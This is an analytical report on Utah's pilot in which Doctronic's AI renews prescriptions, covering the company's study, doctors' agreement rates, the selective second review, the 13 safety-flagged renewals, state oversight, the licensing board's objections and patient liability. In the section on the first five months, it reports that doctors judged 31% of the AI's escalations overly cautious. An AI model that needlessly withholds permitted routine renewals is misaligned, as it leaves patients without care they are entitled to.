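Doctronic could make better use of the same number of reviews by sampling some medicines more heavily than others. If 20 of the 1,000 monthly renewals were for blood thinners, a random 5% sample would include one on average and have a 36% chance of including none. Doctors could instead review all 20 and choose the other 30 cases at random from the remaining medicines, for the same total of 50. The contract's "structured sampling approach" seems to allow this, although the state's letter mentions only random sampling.

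## What the results so far show

### The study before the launch

Before the launch, Doctronic relied on the urgent-care study that supported its application. The study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), compared the company's AI with human clinicians across 500 consecutive telehealth visits in the first week of March 2025. All eight authors belonged to Doctronic's research group. Each patient first chatted by text with the AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. The patient then saw a board-certified clinician by video.

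The company's figures come from an OpenAI language model that compared the written notes. It rated the top diagnoses as matching in 81% of visits (405 visits) and the treatment plans as compatible in 99.2%. At least one of the AI's top four diagnoses matched the clinician's in 95.4% of visits.

The comparison was not fully independent, because the clinicians received the AI's note before they met the patient and could use as much of it as they liked. A clinician who has just read "acute bronchitis" is more likely to write it, and the study would count that as a match. On average, the two versions had fewer than 9% of their words in common, which suggests that the clinicians didn't copy the notes, but they could still have adopted the AI's diagnosis and written it up in their own words.

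The 99.2% figure also comes from a lenient measure. The language model only checked whether the two plans were consistent and safe, allowing for minor differences, and many diagnoses lead to the same plan. A patient with a virus gets much the same advice whether the diagnosis is recorded as a viral infection or viral pharyngitis. When the same model scored how similarly a clinician would interpret the two notes, on a scale from 0 to 10, the average was only 6.1.

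A physician then reviewed 97 visits in which the model had found no match between the top diagnoses, although the reported 405 matches would leave only 95. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 visits and the clinician's in 9. In another 36, the diagnoses were actually the same, and counting those as matches would raise the match rate to about 88%. In the last 17, the physician couldn't tell which note was better. The paper's abstract counts those as "equivalent", which overstates the result. After a few pairs, the physician could also recognize the AI's notes by their style.

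Agreement with a clinician doesn't establish that the AI was right. Hayat and colleagues describe an earlier study of K Health's AI, which agreed with clinicians in only 56.8% of 461 visits. But expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal more often than the clinicians' (77.1% against 67.1%). High agreement can also be misleading if both make the same mistake.

The bigger problem for the Utah pilot is that the study didn't test renewals. The most common complaints were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, which usually get better within weeks. The patients had a median age of 39, but 53% had at least two chronic conditions, so many probably took long-term medicines. The researchers didn't ask whether those patients should keep taking those medicines. A fair test would have used real renewal requests, including some where the old prescription was no longer safe.

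### The first five months

The pilot's results are much more relevant. In May 2026 the state published data from the first five months. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gave the number of cases. The number matters because with only 100 recommendations, for instance, an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a long-run rate from about 84% to 95%.

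The published percentages have different denominators, so the counts below restate them per 1,000 requests on which the AI made a decision.

| What happened | Published share | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72% of all cases | 720 |
| The first doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information | 9% of recommendations | 65 |
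| The AI escalated the case | 28% of all cases | 280 |
| The doctor considered the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| The doctor considered it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

The first doctor and the AI agreed in 848 of the 1,000 cases (655 + 193), or about 85%. The doctors judged the AI too cautious in 87 of the other cases and too ready to renew in 65. Erring toward caution is reasonable for a new system, since a needless escalation usually does less harm than a wrong renewal. Doctronic could remove this tendency by tuning the AI to approve more renewals.

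The 91% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because most renewal requests are routine and even a system that approved everything would often agree with the doctor. If the doctors would have renewed the medicine in all 87 cases they called overly cautious, a program that recommended every renewal without asking any questions would have matched the first doctor in 742 of the 1,000 cases (655 + 87), or 74%. The AI's 85% is better, but by a smaller margin than 91% would have been.

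The results provide some evidence that the AI can tell easy cases from hard ones. Doctors wanted more before renewing in only 9% of the cases it recommended for renewal, but they thought a human should handle 69% of the cases it escalated. If the AI had escalated at random, the two figures should have been about the same. Part of the difference may come from the doctors knowing what the AI had decided, since in Phase One they review its decisions. A doctor who reads "escalated for possible complications" will probably look for complications.

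The data also describe only the people who chose to use the service. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that nobody could yet characterize the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals "with confidence", partly because of "an unknown self-selection bias in users". Users may be younger and healthier than most patients on long-term medicines, which would make their renewals easier for the AI to handle, or they may be people without a regular doctor, whose conditions nobody has checked for years. The state would need the patients' ages, medicines and conditions to find out.

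### What the second doctor adds

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement between its AI and human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic. That figure is the share of the AI's recommendations for which at least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate. A second doctor reviewed the case when the first wanted more information before approving the renewal.

But no second doctor reviewed the cases that the first had approved. The extra review could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse, so the combined figure could not fall below the initial 91%.

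97% of 720 recommendations is 698, so the second doctors must have sided with the AI in about 43 of the 65 disputed cases (698 − 655), or roughly two thirds. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true share could be from about 59% to 74%. In the remaining 22 cases, neither doctor thought the AI had gathered enough information to justify the renewal.

The second doctor may well have been right in most of the 43 cases. Doctors differ in how many tests they want, and a first reviewer who asks for recent lab results before renewing an allergy tablet is being too strict. But a second opinion doesn't settle whether the renewal was safe. In the harder version of Ruth's case, her March blood test showed too much potassium and she didn't know. A first doctor who asked to see that result would have been right. If a second doctor then decided her answers were reassuring enough, her renewal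 would count as a success in the 97%.

A fairer design would also have sent the second doctors some of the cases the first doctor approved. If the second doctors were as strict as the first, they would have approved 655 of the 720 recommendations had they seen them all. They approved 43 of the disputed cases, so they would have approved 612 of the others and questioned 43 that the first doctor had approved. The AI's score would then depend heavily on how agreement was counted.

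| A recommendation counts as right if | Recommendations out of 720 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one doctor approves | 698 | 97% |
| The first doctor approves | 655 | 91% |
| Both doctors approve | 612 (estimate) | 85% |

More lenient second doctors would bring the last row closer to 91%. The estimate is rough, but each row is a defensible way to score the same AI on the same cases, and Doctronic chose the most flattering one. The 91% better summarizes how often a doctor agrees with the AI's recommendation to renew, because it doesn't depend on which cases get a second review.

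In slides for its medical board, the State of Utah claimed that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The five-month figures can't confirm this, because they include no second opinions on the approved cases. In the disputed cases, which did get a second opinion, the doctors agreed with each other only about a third of the time. Under the assumption above, two doctors would give the same answer in 634 of the 720 cases (612 approved by both and 22 by neither), or 88%. That is close to the AI's 91%, so the claim is plausible.

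### Fewer than 600 out of 2,317

On October 22, 2026, the public radio station KUER published a larger set of figures in *Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say*. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained the data, which Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 renewal requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600.

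That is less than 26% of the requests, which is hard to reconcile with the 72% in the five-month data. At 72%, the AI would have recommended renewal in about 1,670 of the 2,317 requests, and the first doctors would have approved about 1,520 of those recommendations.

"Completed by the AI" probably means that the AI recommended the renewal and the doctor signed it without taking over, since the AI can't have acted alone, at least during Phase One. Under that reading, the May percentages must come from a fairly small sample, because they cover only part of a period with fewer than 600 such renewals.

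Nonalgorithmic's summary does not make clear where the other 1,700 or so requests ended. They could have left the process at several points, with very different implications.

| Where a request may have ended | What a large number would suggest |
|---|---|
| The identity, location or prescription check failed | The service has a technical problem, or many people tried it from outside Utah |
| The medicine wasn't on the formulary | Demand is broader than the list allows |
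| The patient gave up partway through | The process is too long or confusing, or people were only curious |
| The AI escalated and a doctor took over | Patients may have got their medicine, but the AI saved less work than Doctronic hoped |
| The AI recommended renewal and the doctor refused | The AI is less reliable than the May data suggest |

These cases are hard to classify. For example, the Axios reporter's request in January was refused, so it would not count as completed by the AI, but nobody went without medicine because of it.

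If the May percentages still held, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it decided, and doctors approved 91% of those recommendations. Fewer than 600 completed renewals would then come from at most about 920 decisions, because 920 × 0.72 × 0.91 is about 600. By this rough estimate, at least 1,400 requests, most of the total, would have ended before the AI made any clinical decision.

Alternatively, the AI may have escalated far more often than in the early data. If every request had reached a decision and doctors had taken over every request the AI didn't renew, about three quarters would have gone to a human. The AI would then mainly be collecting information for Doctronic's telehealth doctors, which might still be useful but isn't what the state set out to test. Both explanations may be partly true. The state could settle the question by publishing how many requests ended at each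 step, which Doctronic should be able to count from the logs the contract requires.

Some of the 2,317 requests may be repeated attempts. If a patient's first request fails because of a blurry selfie and they try three more times, the total could include all four attempts. Pavelle described repeat use to Fierce Healthcare as "off the charts", but that probably also includes many patients with several medicines to renew.

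The total of 2,317 requests also makes it seem very unlikely that Phase One covered only the first 250 patients who made a request. The pilot was still in that phase in about August, so those patients would have had to make more than nine requests each on average. Either the state was counting cases by drug class, as Nonalgorithmic and several earlier reports describe, or it was counting only patients who got a renewal, or it had extended the phase.

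### Safety reports and 13 flagged renewals

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident to it. By then, the Office had received two monthly reports. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the supervising doctors as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

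These early signs are encouraging, but they depend mostly on what Doctronic noticed and how it rated its own mistakes. The Office did not publish the number of cases in each category, so readers can't tell how many renewals the "minor-to-moderate" category includes or what the AI missed in them.

The absence of reported incidents is also weaker evidence of safety for this service than it would be for a surgical robot, where everyone in the room can see what goes wrong. If a patient renews ibuprofen for 90 days and has a bleeding ulcer in the tenth week, the hospital will probably record the painkiller as a cause, but the staff have no particular reason to ask who renewed it, and the patient may not think to tell Doctronic. The company has said publicly that the pilot has had no adverse events, a statement cited by Nonalgorithmic. That may be true, but Doctronic would have to follow up with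 patients for months to know.

The most worrying figure so far comes from the later data, in which Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals with safety concerns where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The summary doesn't give the number of renewals reviewed. The rate would be roughly 2% if that number was about 600, and higher if it was smaller. At 2%, two doctors would have objected on safety grounds to about 20 of every 1,000 renewals the AI issued in Phase Two, and the pharmacy would receive all 20 before any doctor looked at them.

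Those 13 cases may be the same kind as the 3% left out of Doctronic's 97% agreement figure. In the five-month data, neither doctor supported the renewal in 3% of the AI's recommendations. Thirteen is 3% of about 430, which is consistent with a total below 600. If so, "97% agreement" and "13 safety flags" describe the same results, although a reader who sees only the 97% may not think to ask what happened to the 13 patients.

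The significance of the 13 cases depends on who raised the concerns and how serious they were. If Doctronic's doctors raised the concerns during prior review, they should have stopped the renewals before the pharmacy received them, and Phase One worked as intended. If outside clinicians raised them later, one of Doctronic's doctors had presumably already approved each renewal, and the patients may have taken the medicine. The 13 cases would then be evidence of problems with both the doctors' review and the AI. A concern could be anything from an overdue thyroid test to a dangerous drug combination. The Office should publish a short description of each case without identifying the patient.

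Even a well-described 2% is hard to judge because there is no comparable figure for ordinary renewals. Busy clinics also renew medicines they shouldn't. If two doctors reviewed 600 renewals from a typical Utah practice, they would surely object to some, possibly more than 13. Utah could run that comparison fairly cheaply. Without it, neither Doctronic nor its critics can say whether the AI is safer or more dangerous than ordinary renewal.

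There is even less evidence of benefit. None of the published figures show whether patients missed fewer doses. If only a quarter of requests end in a renewal completed by the AI, the time saved per request is probably much less than the company's account of a few minutes suggests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy passed on believable anecdotes about support in several languages, availability at any hour, immediate answers and, in some cases, a more thorough medical history than patients usually give. For example, a Spanish speaker who works nights may find Doctronic much easier to use than a clinic that opens at nine.

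### Who is checking the results

Nearly all of these figures come from Doctronic. Its own doctors reviewed the AI's recommendations, and the company reported the results to the state. This doesn't mean the doctors were dishonest, and they did question 9% of the recommendations. But Doctronic needs high agreement between its doctors and the AI to move to the next phase, so an outside review would be much stronger evidence.

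Mello complained early on that there were no plans for one. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, a summary of her commentary from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, also noted how little information there was about the system's performance. The American College of Physicians urged the state's medical board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without "clear, independently validated evidence" that they are safe, effective and equitable.

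The state has since responded to this criticism, at least partly. By about August, the Office had begun an independent review of the pilot's data, according to Fierce Healthcare. Nonalgorithmic describes the reviewers as 10 volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor, and they were still working in the fall.

Ten volunteer clinicians could review 600 renewals, with two of them reading each one, if each took 120 cases. At five minutes per case, that would take each person 10 hours. The volunteers would have no obvious financial interest in the outcome. But people who volunteer to review a medical AI may already have strong opinions about it, and the state would need to assign cases at random to keep those opinions from shaping the results.

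The design of the review matters more than whether the reviewers are paid. If the volunteers read the same conversations as Doctronic's doctors, with the AI's recommendation at the top, they can catch a careless approval but will miss the same hidden blood test as the doctors. They should decide each case before they learn what the AI and the first doctor decided. They should also review a good number of the renewals that everyone approved, because any undetected mistakes would be among them.

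Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported on October 5 that the state had announced an expanded program with outside evaluators. The program ranges from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Four days later, Bruce reported that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two of the largest health systems in the state, had signed on to Utah's AI experiment. They may be the evaluators, but signing on could also mean taking part in the new pilots. It is uncertain how much of the work will concern Doctronic.

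A health system would be unusually well placed to evaluate renewals because it holds records that Doctronic's AI can't see. Some Doctronic users must also be patients of Intermountain or the university. With their permission, an evaluator could check the AI's renewals against their full records and find out whether any of these patients later went to the hospital because of the medicine, even if they never reported a problem to Doctronic.

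## Who oversees the pilot and who answers for errors

For most of the pilot's first year, the state supervised Doctronic mainly through reports the company wrote itself. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires one every month. Each report must give the number of requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also include complaints, observations by Doctronic's physicians, and excerpts from a random sample of requests. A final report, due within 30 days after the agreement ends, must describe any harm to users and any lawsuits.

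Doctronic must also report every complaint it receives and any "adverse health outcome resulting from a renewal" that it learns about. Under that wording, Doctronic has to decide whether a renewal caused the harm before it reports it. Harm from a delay doesn't seem to count. For example, if a patient on apixaban had a stroke while waiting four days for a doctor, the stroke would not have resulted from a renewal.

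The contract sets no deadline for these reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is stricter with its newer "care pathway" pilots, in which AI also diagnoses and treats conditions such as acne. According to the Office's FAQ, companies in those pilots must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every decision. The Office could impose the same rule on Doctronic, because the contract lets it require further safeguards.

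The Office depends on Doctronic for almost everything it knows about individual renewals, including the agreement rates and the risk rating of each disagreement. Doctronic also chooses the excerpts. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah was mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith" and should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

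The Office does have some sources of information besides Doctronic. Patients can complain to it directly, and the Utah Code requires it to audit participants regularly. The Office says in its FAQ that it verifies the key figures, although it doesn't appear to have published an audit of Doctronic. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board list "third-party validation of reported data" as an enhancement, which suggests that the pilot began without it. An audit could confirm that doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations, but it would be much less likely to reveal that a patient had gone to the hospital without telling Doctronic.

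### Changing or ending the agreement

The Office's director can amend Doctronic's safety procedures in writing after consulting the Division. If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the Division can take its usual enforcement action. The Office can end the agreement at any time, even without a breach, and the statute gives Doctronic no property right in participating.

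The agreement has changed since it was signed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that each medication group now advances to Phase Two separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and only with the Office's approval. This replaces the signed contract's count of 250 patients and confirms the count by drug class given in several early reports. Butalbital, like flecainide, is no longer on the formulary.

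Ending the agreement wouldn't protect everyone. Doctronic loses its legal relief as soon as it receives notice, but a patient could by then be two weeks into a 90-day supply. Contacting those patients would be urgent if the Office had ended the pilot over a dangerous fault, yet the contract doesn't require Doctronic to do it.

### The medical board's letter

A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Division, has no such role. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* describes how the licensing board's members confronted Boyd at their March 2026 meeting. Several said the pilot essentially amounted to practicing medicine without a license. Smith, the chair, feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

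Eleven of the board's 14 members, eight physicians and three physician assistants, signed a letter on April 20 asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this reassessment, the board said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that it learned of the agreement only after the service went live.

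Boyd and Steinagel refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, they wrote that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor reviewed every decision in Phase One. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it incorporated many of their suggestions. They didn't name the reviewers or say which suggestions they had left out. In a footnote, they complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting.

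The department told KUER that state law didn't require it to consult the board. That is probably correct, because the statute requires consulting the relevant agency, and the Division signed the contract. But it is a poor reason for leaving the board out. Doctronic's own application describes the pilot as an opportunity for the medical board to learn and craft policy, and the state had more than a month between the signing and the launch to tell the board.

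### How far the state's reply holds

The reply gives a good reason not to suspend Phase One. A doctor could already refuse any renewal, even with no more information than the AI had. That reason would no longer apply after Phase One, when doctors would review renewals only after they were issued, and eventually only a sample of them.

Boyd and Steinagel also listed safeguards that continue in every phase: the AI's clinical questions, the escalation rules, and regular visits to a physician. These safeguards address the board's concern only if an interview by an AI counts as clinical reassessment, which is the point in dispute. The state invited the board to review the data but didn't promise to wait for its opinion on each medication group's results before moving that group into Phase Two.

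The board's argument is also too strong if taken literally, because doctors often write prescriptions with several refills, which patients collect without any reassessment. A more defensible argument is that a clinician should reassess the patient periodically, and the contract's vague limit on repeat renewals doesn't guarantee that.

Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, agreed that the state should suspend the pilot and redesign it. He told KUER that the current design could harm patients and still produce data too poor to learn from.

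Relations have since improved, at least formally. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the board has set up an AI working group that meets with it regularly. The group's members comment on proposals and safeguards and help find clinical experts. The state has also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. But the working group has no veto, and the Division still decides whether to sign an agreement.

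### Physician groups and the case for the pilot

In a letter to the board on June 25, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that concordance alone doesn't show that the AI is safe to use independently. It wanted evaluators to check whether the AI misses significant problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or works worse for historically underserved groups. It also warned of "automation bias", clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much.

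Automation bias can make concordance misleading. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals, of which 20 are wrong. A careful doctor catches 15 of the 20 and approves everything else, so concordance is 98.5%. A doctor who has come to trust the AI catches only five, so concordance rises to 99.5% even though 10 more patients receive a wrong renewal.

The American Medical Association has taken a similar position. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank that promotes state laws to license AI medical services, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an economic interest in who may prescribe, as Doctronic does in expanding, but those interests don't show whether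 the AI can recognize a dangerous renewal.

Margaret Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce, told Fortune that the pilot could show where AI can responsibly handle low-risk care, lower costs and improve access. Mello has criticized the pilot's accountability and evaluation, but she wrote that it deserves analysis, "not dismissal out of hand", given the shortage of doctors in rural areas, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The state's slides list her as a member of its advisory group on healthcare AI.

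The access argument is strongest for people who would otherwise go without medicine. Someone who has run out of levothyroxine and can't see a doctor for a month is probably better off with an AI renewal than with nothing. A patient whose clinic answers within a day gains much less, and may lose a check by a doctor who has their test results.

The cost to patients is low for now. Medical Economics reported in January that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit to patients whose requests the AI didn't clear. Doctronic seems to have dropped the fee since. If it still offers the free visit, escalated patients don't have to pay the usual $39.

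Even without AI, doctors may be able to save some of the time they spend on renewals. In its application, Doctronic cites an American Medical Association article's claim that physicians could save two hours a day by writing prescriptions that last a year. Year-long prescriptions would eliminate many renewals, but they wouldn't help people who have no doctor to write them.

### One wrong renewal

In the harder version of Ruth's case, her March blood test showed too much potassium, but she hadn't read the clinic's message. Suppose the AI recommends another 90 days of lisinopril, a Doctronic doctor approves it, and her pharmacy fills it. Six weeks later, the high potassium disturbs her heart rhythm, and she spends four days in the hospital.

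The Division can discipline the people it licenses, and Ruth could get compensation through a legal claim. The contract limits the Division's power to discipline much more than it limits her claim.

| Who | Discipline by the Division | A claim by Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | None for an authorized renewal, if the company follows the contract | Possible |
| A doctor who is only the named prescriber | None | Possible |
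| The doctor who reviewed her case | Unclear | Possible |
| The pharmacist | Possible | Possible |
| The state | Not applicable | Utah law rules it out |

Doctronic is the most obvious party to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract makes the company "fully responsible" for operating and monitoring its service, and preserves every legal remedy for people it harms. Ruth would still have to prove her case, most likely by showing that Doctronic's carelessness caused her illness. She could argue that the AI renewed a drug that can raise potassium after asking only whether she had taken the test. Doctronic could reply that she felt well and that many clinics would have renewed the drug too.

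It is hard to predict who would win a lawsuit over an error by the AI. Mello said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't worked out who is liable for such errors, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

**The named prescriber** is a licensed physician whose name appears on the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". These statements are hard to reconcile with Schedule A, which protects a doctor from discipline for merely being the named prescriber. Ruth could still sue, but in Phase Three this doctor might never have seen her file, and the case would depend on whether the physicians had set a reasonable protocol for the AI.

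**The reviewing doctor** is easier to blame in Phase One, because that doctor read Ruth's case and approved the renewal. Blame would depend on whether a careful doctor would have asked for the potassium result. Ruth's lawyer could point out that Doctronic's reviewers requested laboratory results in other cases. In Phase Two, a doctor who reviewed the case a day late couldn't have stopped Ruth from taking the first tablet but could have prevented her from taking most of the rest.

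**The pharmacist** gets no protection from the contract, because Schedule A covers only providers who work for Doctronic. This is odd, since the pharmacist didn't choose to join the pilot. In this case the pharmacist probably did nothing wrong, because the pharmacy couldn't see the blood test. That would change if the pharmacy's own records showed that Ruth had just started spironolactone, which also raises potassium.

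**The state** isn't responsible under the Utah Code for claims arising from a company's participation, and Doctronic has agreed to hold the Office and the Division harmless. Officials answer to the Legislature through a report on the program due before November 30 each year.

Ruth's own clinic had the abnormal test result, and an ordinary renewal request would have given its staff a reason to look at it, but Doctronic doesn't alert the clinic when it renews the medicine. At the March meeting, board members asked about liability, and Boyd told them physicians couldn't opt out because patients choose the service themselves. A claim against a doctor who never knew about the renewal would probably be weak, unless the clinic had handled the test result badly.

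### Terms of service and insurance

In March 2026, Mello noted in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The company has since revised the terms, and the state's slides list clarified liability as one of the pilot's enhancements.

Doctronic's *Terms of Service* now limit most claims to the greater of $200 or what the user paid in the past six months. For Utah renewals, however, the company's total liability can be as high as the limits of the insurance that it or its physician group carries. The broad disclaimers for the free AI chat don't apply to renewals either. This is much better for Ruth, because $200 would cover very little of a four-day hospital stay.

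But Ruth can't tell how much protection the new limit gives her, because neither Doctronic nor the state appears to have published the insurance limits. If a faulty update harmed 30 patients at a cost of $100,000 each, the claims would total $3 million. Under a hypothetical policy limit of $1 million for all claims, Doctronic could argue that it owed only $1 million in total. A court might not enforce the cap, and Doctronic acknowledges in its terms that the law doesn't allow companies to limit every liability.

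Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School. The Office writes in its FAQ that its agreements require companies to carry such insurance or self-insure, and forbid them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. The contract Doctronic signed in October 2025 contains neither provision. The parties may have added them later, or the Office may be describing its newer agreements.

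The terms also send most disputes to private arbitration, where a single arbitrator decides the case without a jury. Patients give up the right to join a class action. They can opt out in writing, but only within 30 days of first registering or agreeing to the terms. If Ruth signed up on the day of her renewal, that deadline passed before she became ill. She could still bring a small enough claim in small claims court. A separate article in the terms covers Utah renewals and overrides these general rules if the two conflict.

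The Office writes that patients retain all their traditional remedies. Under arbitration, Ruth keeps her claim, but a private arbitrator decides it instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision doesn't set a precedent, which may help explain why courts take so long to settle questions about medical AI.

### Getting the records

To prove her case, Ruth would need to know what the AI asked and what she answered. Schedule A exempts the AI from the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic must still log every decision, and its terms indicate that it keeps renewal records even when it deletes an account. Ruth may have a right to copies under federal privacy law, which the contract leaves in force.

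The exemption is hard to justify because a company that already logs each decision could easily give the patient a copy. Ruth could then take it to her own doctor long before she needed a lawyer.

### The Food and Drug Administration

Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Aaron told KUER that an AI prescriber meets the definition of a medical device, which would put it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA enforced that view, Doctronic might have to show evidence of safety before offering the service, and would normally have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to it. That would give regulators a reporting channel besides the company's reports to the Office.

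The FDA has signaled a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency hasn't authorized any AI chatbots but is committed to encouraging medical innovation. A later administration could be stricter, and Utah's agreement would not protect Doctronic from that.

The state's slides for the medical board describe one way to divide oversight in future. The FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor the AI through a "digital residency", and the Division would then enforce the rules as it does for doctors. The Office presents this as a hypothesis to study, alongside other models such as clinical trials and physician-supervised AI.

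For now, the contract makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs and showing it to the Office on request. The company's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said.
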